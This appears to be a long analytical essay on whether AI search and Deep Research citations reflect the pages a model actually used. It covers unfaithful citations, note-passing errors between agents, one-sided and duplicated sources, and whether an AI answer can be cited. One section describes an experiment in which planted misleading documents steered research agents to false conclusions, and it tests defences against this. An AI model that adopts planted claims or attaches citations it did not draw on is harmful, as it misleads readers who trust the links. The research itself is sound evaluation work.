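
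Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The only clear difference was R-Search's higher rate on web text. The lack of improvement isn't very surprising, because the training didn't penalize any of these models for attaching the wrong passage to a right answer. But Khan and Bhuyan gave the models fixed passages instead of letting them search, as they had been trained to do. The models might cite differently when they search.

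The planting shows that a few matching words can be enough to move a marker to a passage that is no evidence for the sentence. It is less clear how much this shows about ordinary citations. After the planting, the cartoon passage does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model that has to answer from the passages could be following its instructions rather literally when it cites that passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading and haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The experiment also doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him.

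### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas and colleagues left the markers unchanged and altered the retrieved passages. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the model again. If the new answer contained the false number, the model had relied on the passages, and if it contained the original number, the model had answered from memory, meaning what it retained from training. They discarded answers that contained neither number.

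One model was asked when Apple made the first iPhone, using passages altered to give the year as 1967. It answered June 29, 1967 and cited two of the passages. This is a faithful citation by Wallat and colleagues' definition, though the statement is absurd. Other passages were altered to date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

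The researchers tested six open models, mostly on questions from the ASQA dataset. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the five Qwen models, the share generally rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. Llama's share was higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is almost twice its size, so size isn't the only factor.

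An early version of the experiment gave much higher rates because it replaced the number in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage could have 2029 in its text and "2016 Summer Olympics" in its title, and the researchers would have counted an answer of 2016 as memory even if the model had copied it from the title. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

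The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model not to move the Seljuks to the nineteenth century. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest change comes closest to measuring what they want. I therefore think 4.6% and 8.5% are the better estimates, though they cover only two models and only claims with numbers.

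Some answers pointed out a possible error in the passages, which was more useful than either of the expected outcomes. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the date but added that it might be an error. About a quarter of its answers included an objection like this along with the date from its training data. Answers from the smaller models almost never did.

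Claims from memory were about as likely to have a citation as other claims. For the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of claims from memory had one, so readers can't tell from a citation marker that the model ignored the passages.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to find these claims with small language models that check whether a passage supports a sentence. The checkers did no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. But the passages in this experiment didn't agree with the answer, because the researchers had removed the number from all of them. A competent checker should have rejected a passage with 1866 as support for 1037. The result is therefore better evidence that these checkers were weak than that checking itself is limited.

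The explanation does apply outside the experiment. On the real web, a page about the Seljuks normally gives 1037, which matches the date in the model's memory. Even a perfect support checker would correctly accept the citation, because it tests only whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the model used the page to write it.

A model can also follow the page when it already has the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without the passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. Abbas and colleagues built a detector based on how much the passages change the probability of the disputed number. It did better than chance, but most of the claims it flagged were false alarms. They conclude that it detects what the model could have written from memory, whether or not it did.

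### Looking inside the model

Readers can't tell the faithful Berlin answer from the post-rationalised one by the text alone, so in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a document with the answer or an unrelated one. They told the model to cite the document only for information that came from the document.

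The researchers then copied the numbers that represent a word inside the model from one run into the other, a few at a time. After each change, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. This technique, called activation patching, shows which parts of the calculation affect whether the model cites.

One such part was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but copying the numbers for that word from the run with the right document was enough to restore the citation. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the name also appears in the document, and to use this mark to decide whether to cite. The numbers for the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that most affected the citation.

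Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel to answering. Their other results fit this. When they amplified by 20% the parts of the model that favour citing, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, and the answers hardly changed.

They didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. The test may also have encouraged the shortcut. The right document repeated the name in the question and the unrelated one usually didn't, so matching names was a good way to decide when to cite. Matching names would be much less useful for choosing among ten pages about Uganda.

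Influence may also be a matter of degree. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave three open models a list of facts that named a footballer's old club, followed by a Wikipedia page that named the new one. When Qwen3-8B wrongly named the old club, the new club had been ahead in some later stages of the calculation and fell behind only at the end. The page had influenced the calculation, but not enough to change the answer.

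### What this leaves unknown about commercial products

The planting and replacement experiments used Command R+, a larger model from 2024, and models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, not the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Larger models can draw on more memorized facts, which could make unfaithful citations more common, but they may also be better at detecting when a page contradicts those facts. The trend among five small Qwen models isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

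Outside researchers can't use some of these methods on commercial models. Activation patching requires access to the model's internal numbers, and the detector that Abbas and colleagues built requires word probabilities that companies don't release for their best models. Replacing facts requires only control over the passages the model is given. Walters and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's models a fixed set of search results, so a similar experiment with altered facts should be possible, although it wouldn't test the live product.

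The study's main experiment offers some indirect evidence. It used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's latest revenue. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 24 of 103 questions right without search. With OpenAI's web search, 93.5% of its answers were right. Luna can't have learned in training about a transfer that happened afterward, so the search results must have influenced most of these answers. This is good evidence that a commercial product can write from what it retrieves. It doesn't show that each citation marker links to the page Luna used, or what happens with older facts, where the model's memory and the page would give the same answer.

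Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and worked from the snippets, so the influence often came from very little text. Walters and colleagues found an "unfaithful" citation, meaning one whose page contradicts the answer, in 2.6% of Luna's answers. A post-rationalised citation would pass their test if the page agreed with the answer, so the 2.6% is not comparable with the rates from the other experiments.

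A faithful citation can also lead to a wrong answer. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and said he was, linking to an article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, five months earlier. If the snippet from the old article named Chriss, as seems likely, the page supported the answer and probably influenced it. The citation would then meet all three conditions for faithfulness.

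Outsiders can also turn search off and see what a model writes without it. Amani and colleagues did this for prompts where the models had chosen to search, and had a language model rate the answers' factual accuracy out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without, while GPT-5.3 averaged 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude could apparently have answered many of these prompts about as well from memory, which makes post-rationalisation possible. But the ratings are rough and don't show where any particular sentence came from.

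### Whether an unfaithful link is still a citation

One could argue that an unfaithful link is not a citation, because it names a page that the sentence doesn't come from. Buchmann and Gurevych take nearly the opposite view. They hold that citations exist so readers can verify an answer, so a model should cite relevant documents even for facts it already has in memory. Wallat and colleagues would rather the model cite itself in that case, or leave the citation out.

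An example in *Citation Failure* shows how these aims can conflict. A user asks about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document gives Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that has the capital in memory needs only the report, so citing only the report accurately reflects what it used. But a reader who doesn't know the capital can't verify the answer from the report alone, so Buchmann and Gurevych count this as a failure. I think they are right in this case, and that it would be pedantic to leave out the document about Kinshasa just to keep an accurate record of what the model used.

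Human authors also add references after writing. A historian might remember that the council closed the bridge at Oxley Mill to lorries in March 2019, write the sentence, and look up the council's notice the next day to add a reference. Few readers would deny that the historian had cited the notice. So a definition of citation that requires the sentence to have come from the cited page is too strict for ordinary scholarship.

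Unlike a model that attaches a page because some words match, the historian reads the notice and would change the sentence if the notice said April. A more reasonable condition might therefore be that the page could have corrected the sentence, whether or not the sentence came from it. The replacement experiment comes close to testing this. With a small change to the date, both Qwen models followed the passages in more than 90% of the claims that the researchers could classify. A system that writes first and searches afterwards would fail the condition unless it also revised its text.

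The order matters most because a model that looks only for a page that agrees with its sentence hides the pages that disagree. Suppose ten pages date the closure of the bridge, eight to April and two to March, and the model has March in memory. If it writes March and then looks for a page that agrees, it will link to one of the two. A reader who opens the link will find March and no sign of the eight pages that say April. Reading the pages first wouldn't guarantee the right month, but those eight could then influence the sentence. The citations of β amyloid papers that Greenberg traced hid disagreement in a similar way.

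An unfaithful link also misleads anyone who wants to know why the answer is wrong, or whether it will improve. If the council corrects a mistake in its notice, a sentence that depends on the notice should change the next time someone asks, but one that the model wrote from memory may stay the same until the company trains a new model, even with a link to the corrected notice beside it. The page also gets credit for something the model learned elsewhere.

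These are good reasons to object to unfaithful links, but not to deny that they are citations. If the page supports the sentence, a reader can open it and verify the claim, however the link got there. Calling the page a "source" is harder to defend, because the information came from elsewhere. The distinction matters more to readers who don't open the link, because they are trusting that the page shaped the sentence or could have corrected it.

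## Whether a report built from many pages represents them

A Deep Research report can give a false picture of the evidence even when every sentence in it matches its linked page. The agent that wrote the report may have seen only notes on the pages. The report's main conclusion may go further than any of the pages do, and the pages may be a lopsided selection or copies of one another.

### Notes passed between agents

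*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source Deep Research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work in roughly the same way. A searcher fetches web pages and reduces them to extracts or short summaries. A researcher reads these and writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts it chapter by chapter.

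The orchestrator therefore works largely from notes about extracts. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. To find out where the message changes, they compared each agent's output only with the material that agent had received. They distinguish four errors:

- Hallucination: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only through text that had no citation of its own.
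- Uncited output: the agent had a citation for the sentence and dropped it. One AI-Q report paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without the link that the researcher's note had supplied.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations but not all. One researcher cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI, and added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, which the note didn't cite.

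A hallucination in this sense can still be true. One AI-Q report cited a Japanese study of food safety and included details that weren't in the orchestrator's input, although the study's page discusses some of them. The model may have known the study from its training, in which case this is post-rationalisation.

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
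|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the results for a query together, which may be why it did so much worse than the other two. But the systems also run on different models, so the design may not be the only cause. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model at every stage, and its orchestrator often invented a statistic and attached it to a page.

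Cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed support in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues traced the failures back through the agents and found that 84.7% of AI-Q's errors (200 of 236) arose at the orchestrator. About 30% of those were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes.

This seems inconsistent with the table, where AI-Q's researcher has more than twice the orchestrator's error rate. One reason is that the final report doesn't use every note. Another is that the tracing method starts from the report and stops at the first agent whose output doesn't match its input. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes both errors to the orchestrator. Better notes might therefore help with more than the remaining 15%.

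The researchers tested two fixes separately on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One replaced the notes from AI-Q's researcher agent with the raw extracts, so the orchestrator read text from the pages themselves. This raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither fix changed the reports' quality scores much. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain in recall could be well below five points. The diagnosis comes from only 20 questions, and the model's error classifications matched people's on 76% of a sample.

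### Does the report cite at second hand?

Scholars mark a secondary citation with "as cited in". By the same convention, an orchestrator that has read only a researcher's note on a page should cite the page "as summarized by the researcher". None of the three systems is designed to do this, so their reports seem to contain many unmarked secondary citations.

In the three systems, the orchestrator makes the final edits, and the agent that read the extract doesn't check the result. This weakens the argument that the agents are parts of a single author. One human co-author may read a source and another may write the sentence about it, and nobody expects the footnote to record this. But the co-author who read the source normally sees the finished article and can object to a sentence that misstates it.

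AI-Q's notes have errors in 71% of their sentences, so it matters a great deal whether the writer saw the page or the note. If the notes matched their sources 99% of the time, this would matter little, and the single-author reply would be fairly convincing.

MS-Agent's final reports occasionally cite the ID number of an internal note instead of a web page. This accidentally marks the citation as secondary and correctly identifies what the writing agent read, but it is useless to a reader who can't open the note.

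Not every research agent works from notes. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, ran two agents through their providers' APIs. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 cited an average of 35 sources per report without opening any pages. It wrote from the search results, which in Anthropic's system include text from the pages, so its citations weren't second-hand. But it had seen only the text that the search tool returned.

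### Conclusions that no single page contains

Even an agent that reads every page in full has to combine what it reads. This produces synthesis claims, which rest on several pages but appear on none of them. In an invented example, a Deep Research report concludes that closing the Oxley Mill bridge to lorries tripled lorry traffic on Station Road, and gives three citations. The first links to the council's notice of the closure in March 2019, the second to traffic counts of 40 lorries a day on Station Road in 2018 and 120 in 2020, and the third to a map on which Station Road is the only other route across the river.

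Each page supports part of the sentence, but none attributes the extra traffic to the closure. The traffic might have increased for another reason, such as a quarry opening on Station Road in the same year.

Under Liu and colleagues' definition of citation precision, all three markers fail because the pages, even together, don't fully support the sentence. They get the same score as a link to the page about repainting the bridge. A checker who looked only for relevant facts would pass all three. The reader can't learn from either verdict that the facts came from the pages and the causal claim came from the system.

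Combining pages is sometimes less risky. The word "tripled" also appears on none of the three pages, but readers can check it by dividing 120 by 40. They need a warning only when the pages could all be right and the conclusion still be wrong.

Accurate markers would link each claim to the page that supports it and label the conclusion as an inference. The report could link the closure date to the notice, the traffic counts to their source, and the absence of another route to the map. It could then say "The closure probably caused much of this increase", with a marker such as "inference from 1, 2 and 3". That label is better than no marker, because an unmarked sentence looks like one with a missing citation.

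Human reviewers make inferences like this all the time, and these provide much of the value of a good review. Readers treat them as the reviewer's judgement and can argue with the reviewer. When an AI report puts three numbered links after the inference, the inference looks like a finding made by three other people.

The usual measures may also discourage honest labelling. The sentence about the probable cause lowers citation recall because it needs support and no page supports it. A company that trained an agent only to raise recall would reward it for leaving out such sentences, including the useful ones.

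*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents do this kind of combining when an easier option is available. In each task, two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The researchers then add one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. With that document available, the agents did not consistently find and reconcile the records. An agent that gave the wrong answer could link to the planted document and pass any test of whether the linked page supports the answer, even though no single page states the right one.

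### One misleading page

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often a planted document changes the conclusion of a whole report. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model write documents supporting it. They put these among the pages available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as misled only if it adopted the false conclusion, not if it just quoted or rejected it.

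No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. Planting more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

The timing mattered much more. The document's conclusion was adopted in 40.5% of reports when it arrived before the research started, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Research done after a bad page arrives seems to give the agent some chance to displace it. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the document looked like a research paper, and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. The document's position in the search results had almost no effect.

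The three models that ran the agents could recognize these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including these three, all judged it false when asked to check it with a search tool. The agents didn't use this ability when preparing reports, perhaps because collecting material is a different task from checking a claim.

Without either defence, the share of misled reports from DeerFlow was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. Telling DeerFlow to verify its evidence reduced the share to 37% to 57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20% to 58%. Using both gave 15% to 62%, and for one model the result was worse than with either defence alone.

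Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files. People who give an agent a file usually want it to use the file, so Gemini may have been more likely to accept these documents than web pages.

These percentages show that building a report from many pages gives little protection against one bad page. A sentence based on that page would also pass a citation check, because the page supports it. The percentages don't estimate how often real reports are wrong, since the experiment made sure that a tailor-made falsehood was available.

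### How early pages steer the search

An agent can also reach a misleading conclusion when every page it reads is accurate. If the first study it opens finds that a drug works, it may search for similar studies and stop before it reaches those that found no effect. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an "anchor effect" and a "homogeneity bias" in six agents. According to Sharma and Suchdev's summary, the agents favoured evidence that they found early or repeatedly.

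Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, treat the pages an agent reads as a sample from a fixed pool. Each document gets a score Y between −1 and 1 for the direction of its evidence, and the target is the average over all N documents in the pool:

pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

Suppose 12 of 20 studies favour a drug (+1 each) and 8 count against it (−1 each). The average across all 20 is 0.2, but an agent that opens only four of the favourable studies gets an average of 1. It can describe and cite all four correctly and still give a much too favourable view of the drug.

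Xiao and colleagues tested how much the order of search results matters by giving a public Deep Research agent the same documents twice for each of 36 debatable claims, once with the supporting documents first and once with the opposing ones first. After two documents, the average stance score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, that average put the documents read in the wrong category, for example neutral when the full set was in favour. Each pair of runs started with the same query, but by the fourth search 64% of pairs were using different ones.

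Two documents are a tiny sample, and some of that error would occur even if they were picked at random. In a larger test on questions from medical systematic reviews, in which agents read four studies each, the difference between the two orders was smaller, at 0.24. A commercial agent reads far more than four pages, which should help, unless it keeps looking for pages similar to those it has already read.

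Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

m is the score that a model predicts for a document before the search, and m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool. K is the maximum number of documents the agent can read. For each document the agent read, p is the chance that it would pick that document, and s is the chance that the search would last that long. If every document is equally likely to be picked and the search never stops early, N × p × s equals 1, and the formula corrects the predictions by their average error. A document that the agent was unlikely to pick counts for more because it represents others that the agent skipped.

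After a further adjustment to steady the estimate, the method reduced the average error with the public agent from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read, reduced it to 0.24. The method also requires a complete list of the candidate documents and the agent's probability of choosing each one. Nobody has such a list for the open web, so the method can help test agents, but a reader couldn't apply it to a report.

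### One-sided reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) measured balance in commercial products on 27 August 2025, using 303 questions, 168 of them on debated topics. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. A one-sided answer also counted as overconfident if it had the highest score for confident wording. The table shows the results for the Deep Research products, including Microsoft's "Think Deeper" mode.

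| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations where the cited page supports the statement. The paper gives the range as 40% to 80%. Its text lists Gemini at 40.3%, but its table lists 50.3%. The third column counts relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether or not the answer cites any of those sources for the statement.

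Under this definition, a single sentence for the other side makes an answer balanced, which makes the high rates of one-sidedness remarkable. But many of the questions lean one way. One asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A list of reasons would answer that question, though a good researcher would also mention that its premise is disputed.

The Deep Research products did better on overconfidence, all scoring below 20% while Perplexity's ordinary search reached 81.6%. They tended to hedge their wording even when they left out the other side. This could mislead some readers, since a cautious tone suggests that the writer has considered the objections.

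The support figures need more caution. GPT-5's column has 87.5% for three measures and 12.5% for unsupported statements, which looks like a calculation error. Perplexity's 97.5% for unsupported statements is also hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy, unless nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The model that judged support agreed only moderately with people. These products have also changed since 2025, so the study is more useful as evidence that accurate citations and balance don't always go together than as a guide to any current product.

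### Pages that suit the question badly

A page can also support a sentence and still be poor evidence for it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and examined 761,495 citations. Panels of specialists had rated how suitable each type of source is for each subject, so a personal blog could be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one.

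By these ratings, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable types of source, and 30.6% distorted the page they cited. Most of the citations to unsuitable sources (about 20% of all citations) had no other fault, so checking the sentence against the page would not have caught them.

In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. A reader who saw only the answers would have no reason to trust one more than another.

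Models that chose suitable sources tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 had the lowest share of unsuitable sources, 8.0%, but distorted the page in 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku distorted the page in 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, so the search system behind a model probably affects suitability more than the model itself does.

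Seo and colleagues rated types of source, not individual pages. A toxicology professor's blog gets the same rating as a supplement salesman's, which underrates the professor's. The study also tested ordinary AI search, not Deep Research agents. More reading might help an agent find better pages, but in this study answers with more citations had a higher share of unsuitable citations. The share was 32% for answers with over 20 citations and 22% for those with five or fewer.

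Even authoritative sources can be a poor basis for some conclusions. When the OpenAI agent in Sharma and Suchdev's study compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 94% of its citations were to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. Filings are excellent sources for last year's revenue, but a reader judging the companies' prospects over the next five years would probably also want independent sources.

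### Five pages and one press release

Suppose a haulage firm issues a press release saying that the closure of the Oxley Mill bridge costs local businesses £2 million a year. Five news sites publish it. A Deep Research report gives the figure with five citation markers, and all five pages support the sentence.

The report still has only one source for the figure. If five reporters had each worked it out separately, with a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be 1 in 100,000. If they all copied the press release, they are all wrong whenever the firm is, which may still be one time in ten. The extra links make the figure look better established without adding any evidence, much as the reviews in Greenberg's study did for claims about β amyloid.

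In at least one commercial product, answers often cite several pages that don't have independent origins. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. In 85 of them (33.2%), several cited pages supported the main claim but didn't trace back to at least two independent origins. That is 37% of the 229 answers with more than one supporting page. In another 32 answers, the retrieved pages conflicted and the answer didn't include the conflict.

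Copying is common in the news that these systems search. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article at another outlet. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were the same news agency story run by both outlets, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

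Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They invented claims about people who don't exist and showed each model either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, acceptance of the false claims rose from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4 and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller, from 64% to 76%, and could be chance. But Gemini accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and only 36% when they came with a note that they were rewrites of one story. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better. Gemini's results suggest that a capable model can take shared origins into account if someone points them out, but doesn't reliably infer them.

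Software can't easily identify them either. The program that matched near-copies missed all 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which compares the names and numbers in two articles, caught most of those but only 17% of the pairs in which journalists at different outlets had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

A seemingly related measure in *DeepTRACE* is the smallest share of the listed sources that could support everything the full list supports. For Gemini's Deep Research agent it was 33%, so two thirds of its sources were redundant in this sense. Redundant sources are wasteful only when they are copies. A second, independent traffic count would also be redundant by this measure, even though it would be the most useful page in the report.

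### Compared with a literature review

Human reviewers face the same problems of selection and copying, and in medicine they have developed a partial solution, the systematic review. Before they start, the reviewers write down which databases they will search, with which terms and for which years, and which studies they will include. They then report how many studies they found and why they rejected some. They also try to count each study once, even if it led to several articles. These steps don't guarantee balance, but they let a critic repeat the search and identify where it went wrong.

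Deep Research agents don't normally set such rules. ChatGPT's research plan is the closest thing to a protocol, but it lists what to look into without specifying what counts as good enough evidence. Some agents keep a record of their searches, but it doesn't include their reasons for leaving a page out.

Their searches are also hard to repeat. Sharma and Suchdev ran each of their two agents 18 times on the comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet, sometimes adding a sentence that asked for special attention to growth or resilience. On average, two reports by the Anthropic agent shared 5% of their combined cited sources, compared with 44% for the OpenAI agent.

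The agents also chose their own standards of comparison. When the prompt asked for attention to growth, the OpenAI agent ranked Microsoft higher in four reports because it also considered risk or predictability. The Anthropic agent ranked Alphabet higher in two reports because Alphabet was growing faster. Either standard is defensible, but the user hadn't chosen one, and neither agent asked which to use.

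It would be unfair to hold every AI report to the standard of a systematic review, which can take a team many months. Many reviews by people don't declare a search method either. For many users the alternative is half an hour with a search engine, and an AI that searches broadly may well find more than they would in that time.

There is some evidence that Deep Research agents search broadly. Rao and colleagues found that Google's agent gave an average of 113 web addresses per question and OpenAI's gave 41, while ordinary AI search gave between 3 and 24. Few people would open 113 pages for a question at work. But none of the studies in this section gave the same questions to hurried people, so the claim that an agent finds more of what matters than they would is plausible but untested.

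A single run can still miss a lot. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled (2025)* compared Deep Research products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on scientific literature. The same prompt produced markedly different reports each time, and one report covered only a fraction of the relevant papers. Because the reports differ, a user can find more sources by running the agent several times. The Anthropic agent's 18 reports on Microsoft and Alphabet cited a total of 391 different sources, about eleven times as many as the average report.

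Repeated runs won't help if they all start from the same slanted question, or if the extra pages are copies. Asking the agent separately for the best evidence against its first conclusion would probably improve balance more than running the same prompt again. Someone who receives a report with 113 links can easily mistake it for a complete survey, whereas a hurried person who has read four pages knows they read only four.

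## Whether the AI answer can itself be cited as a source

People cite AI answers for at least three purposes. A journalist writing about AI search can cite an answer as evidence of what a product told a user. An author can name the product to disclose that it helped with the work. A student writing about the bridge at Oxley Mill can cite an answer as authority for saying that the council closed it to lorries in March 2019. The serious disagreement is about the third purpose, but people who argue about whether to "cite ChatGPT" don't always say which purpose they mean.

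### Evidence and disclosure

The writing center at UAGC, an American university, tells students to cite AI output directly only in a paper about AI. There the answer is the thing being studied, so it doesn't have to be true, but the writer needs to record the question, the product, the date and the full answer. One answer is also weak evidence of the product's usual answer, since ChatGPT can retrieve quite different pages when someone repeats a question.

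Disclosing AI use is closer to naming a microscope in a methods section than to citing a source. The University of Idaho's *Citing and Disclosing AI* recommends stating which tool the author used, how they used it, and what they then did with the output. This tells readers how the author did the work without asking them to accept any claim on the tool's authority.

A student who copies the AI's sentence about the bridge has to acknowledge that the product wrote it, or the essay passes off the product's prose as the student's own. The date of the closure still needs a reference to the council's notice, because the acknowledgement doesn't establish it. Nogueira and Rein, in *Chatbots*, a two-part essay on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, suggest a separate mark for sentences taken word for word from a chatbot, so that readers don't mistake the acknowledgement for a citation of an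 information source. Publishers would have to agree on the mark for it to be useful.

Historians call a source primary if it comes from the events or people under study, secondary if it analyses primary sources, and tertiary if, like an encyclopedia, it summarizes what others have written. The same text can change category with the question. The AI answer is a primary source for the journalist, but for the student it is a summary of other people's pages, so it is usually tertiary. (If it summarizes only the council's notice, it is arguably secondary.) Scholars generally use tertiary sources to learn the basics of a subject and find works to cite. But they sometimes cite an encyclopedia for a date, so calling an AI answer tertiary doesn't rule out citing it.

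### The argument against citing it for a fact

The usual argument runs like this:

1. A source must be something readers can consult again.
2. Someone must answer for its claims.
3. An AI answer meets neither condition.
4. So a writer who wants to rely on the answer should cite the page underneath it instead.

The main objection to citing an AI answer used to be that readers could not consult it again. In 2023, APA Style, which sets the American Psychological Association's referencing rules, described ChatGPT's results as "not retrievable by other readers". Most AI products now have a share button that gives a chat its own web address. According to Montana Tech's *Artificial Intelligence*, this is why the major styles revised their templates in 2025. A reader who opens the link sees the answer the writer saw, though Maricopa Community Colleges' *Generative AI* warns that people with the link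 can also continue the chat.

Google's AI Overviews are harder to preserve because they change from search to search. Seneca Polytechnic suggests copying the text of search engine summaries into an appendix, which is a bit clumsy but works.

The condition is also too strict as it stands. Scholars have long cited personal communications, such as letters or conversations, that no reader can look up, as a commenter pointed out to Nogueira and Rein. Nobody can retake a past thermometer reading, so scientists cite the log. Databases change daily, so writers give the date they looked.

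Nogueira and Rein raise two separate objections to chatbot output, that it can't be reproduced and that it can't be traced. But their own example of a proper citation, a line of Darwin's on page 162 of a particular edition of *On the Origin of Species*, requires only that readers can find the line, not that Darwin could write it again. A saved chat is just as easy to look up. An AI answer with links also gives readers more to trace than an unsigned encyclopedia entry without references, at least when the links support the text.

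### Who answers for the claim

The accountability part of the argument seems stronger to me. Nogueira and Rein point out that publishers refuse to accept chatbots as authors because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a text. A writer who cites "OpenAI" for a claim implies that OpenAI is responsible for it. Citing a United Nations report is different, they argue, because organizations are made up of people and can bear responsibility "in a way that chatbot developers simply cannot".

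This doesn't work as stated, because OpenAI is also an organization made up of people. The relevant difference is that someone at the United Nations reads a report and approves its release under the organization's name before it is published. Nobody at OpenAI read the answer about the bridge before the student did, and the company advises users to check the cited sources themselves.

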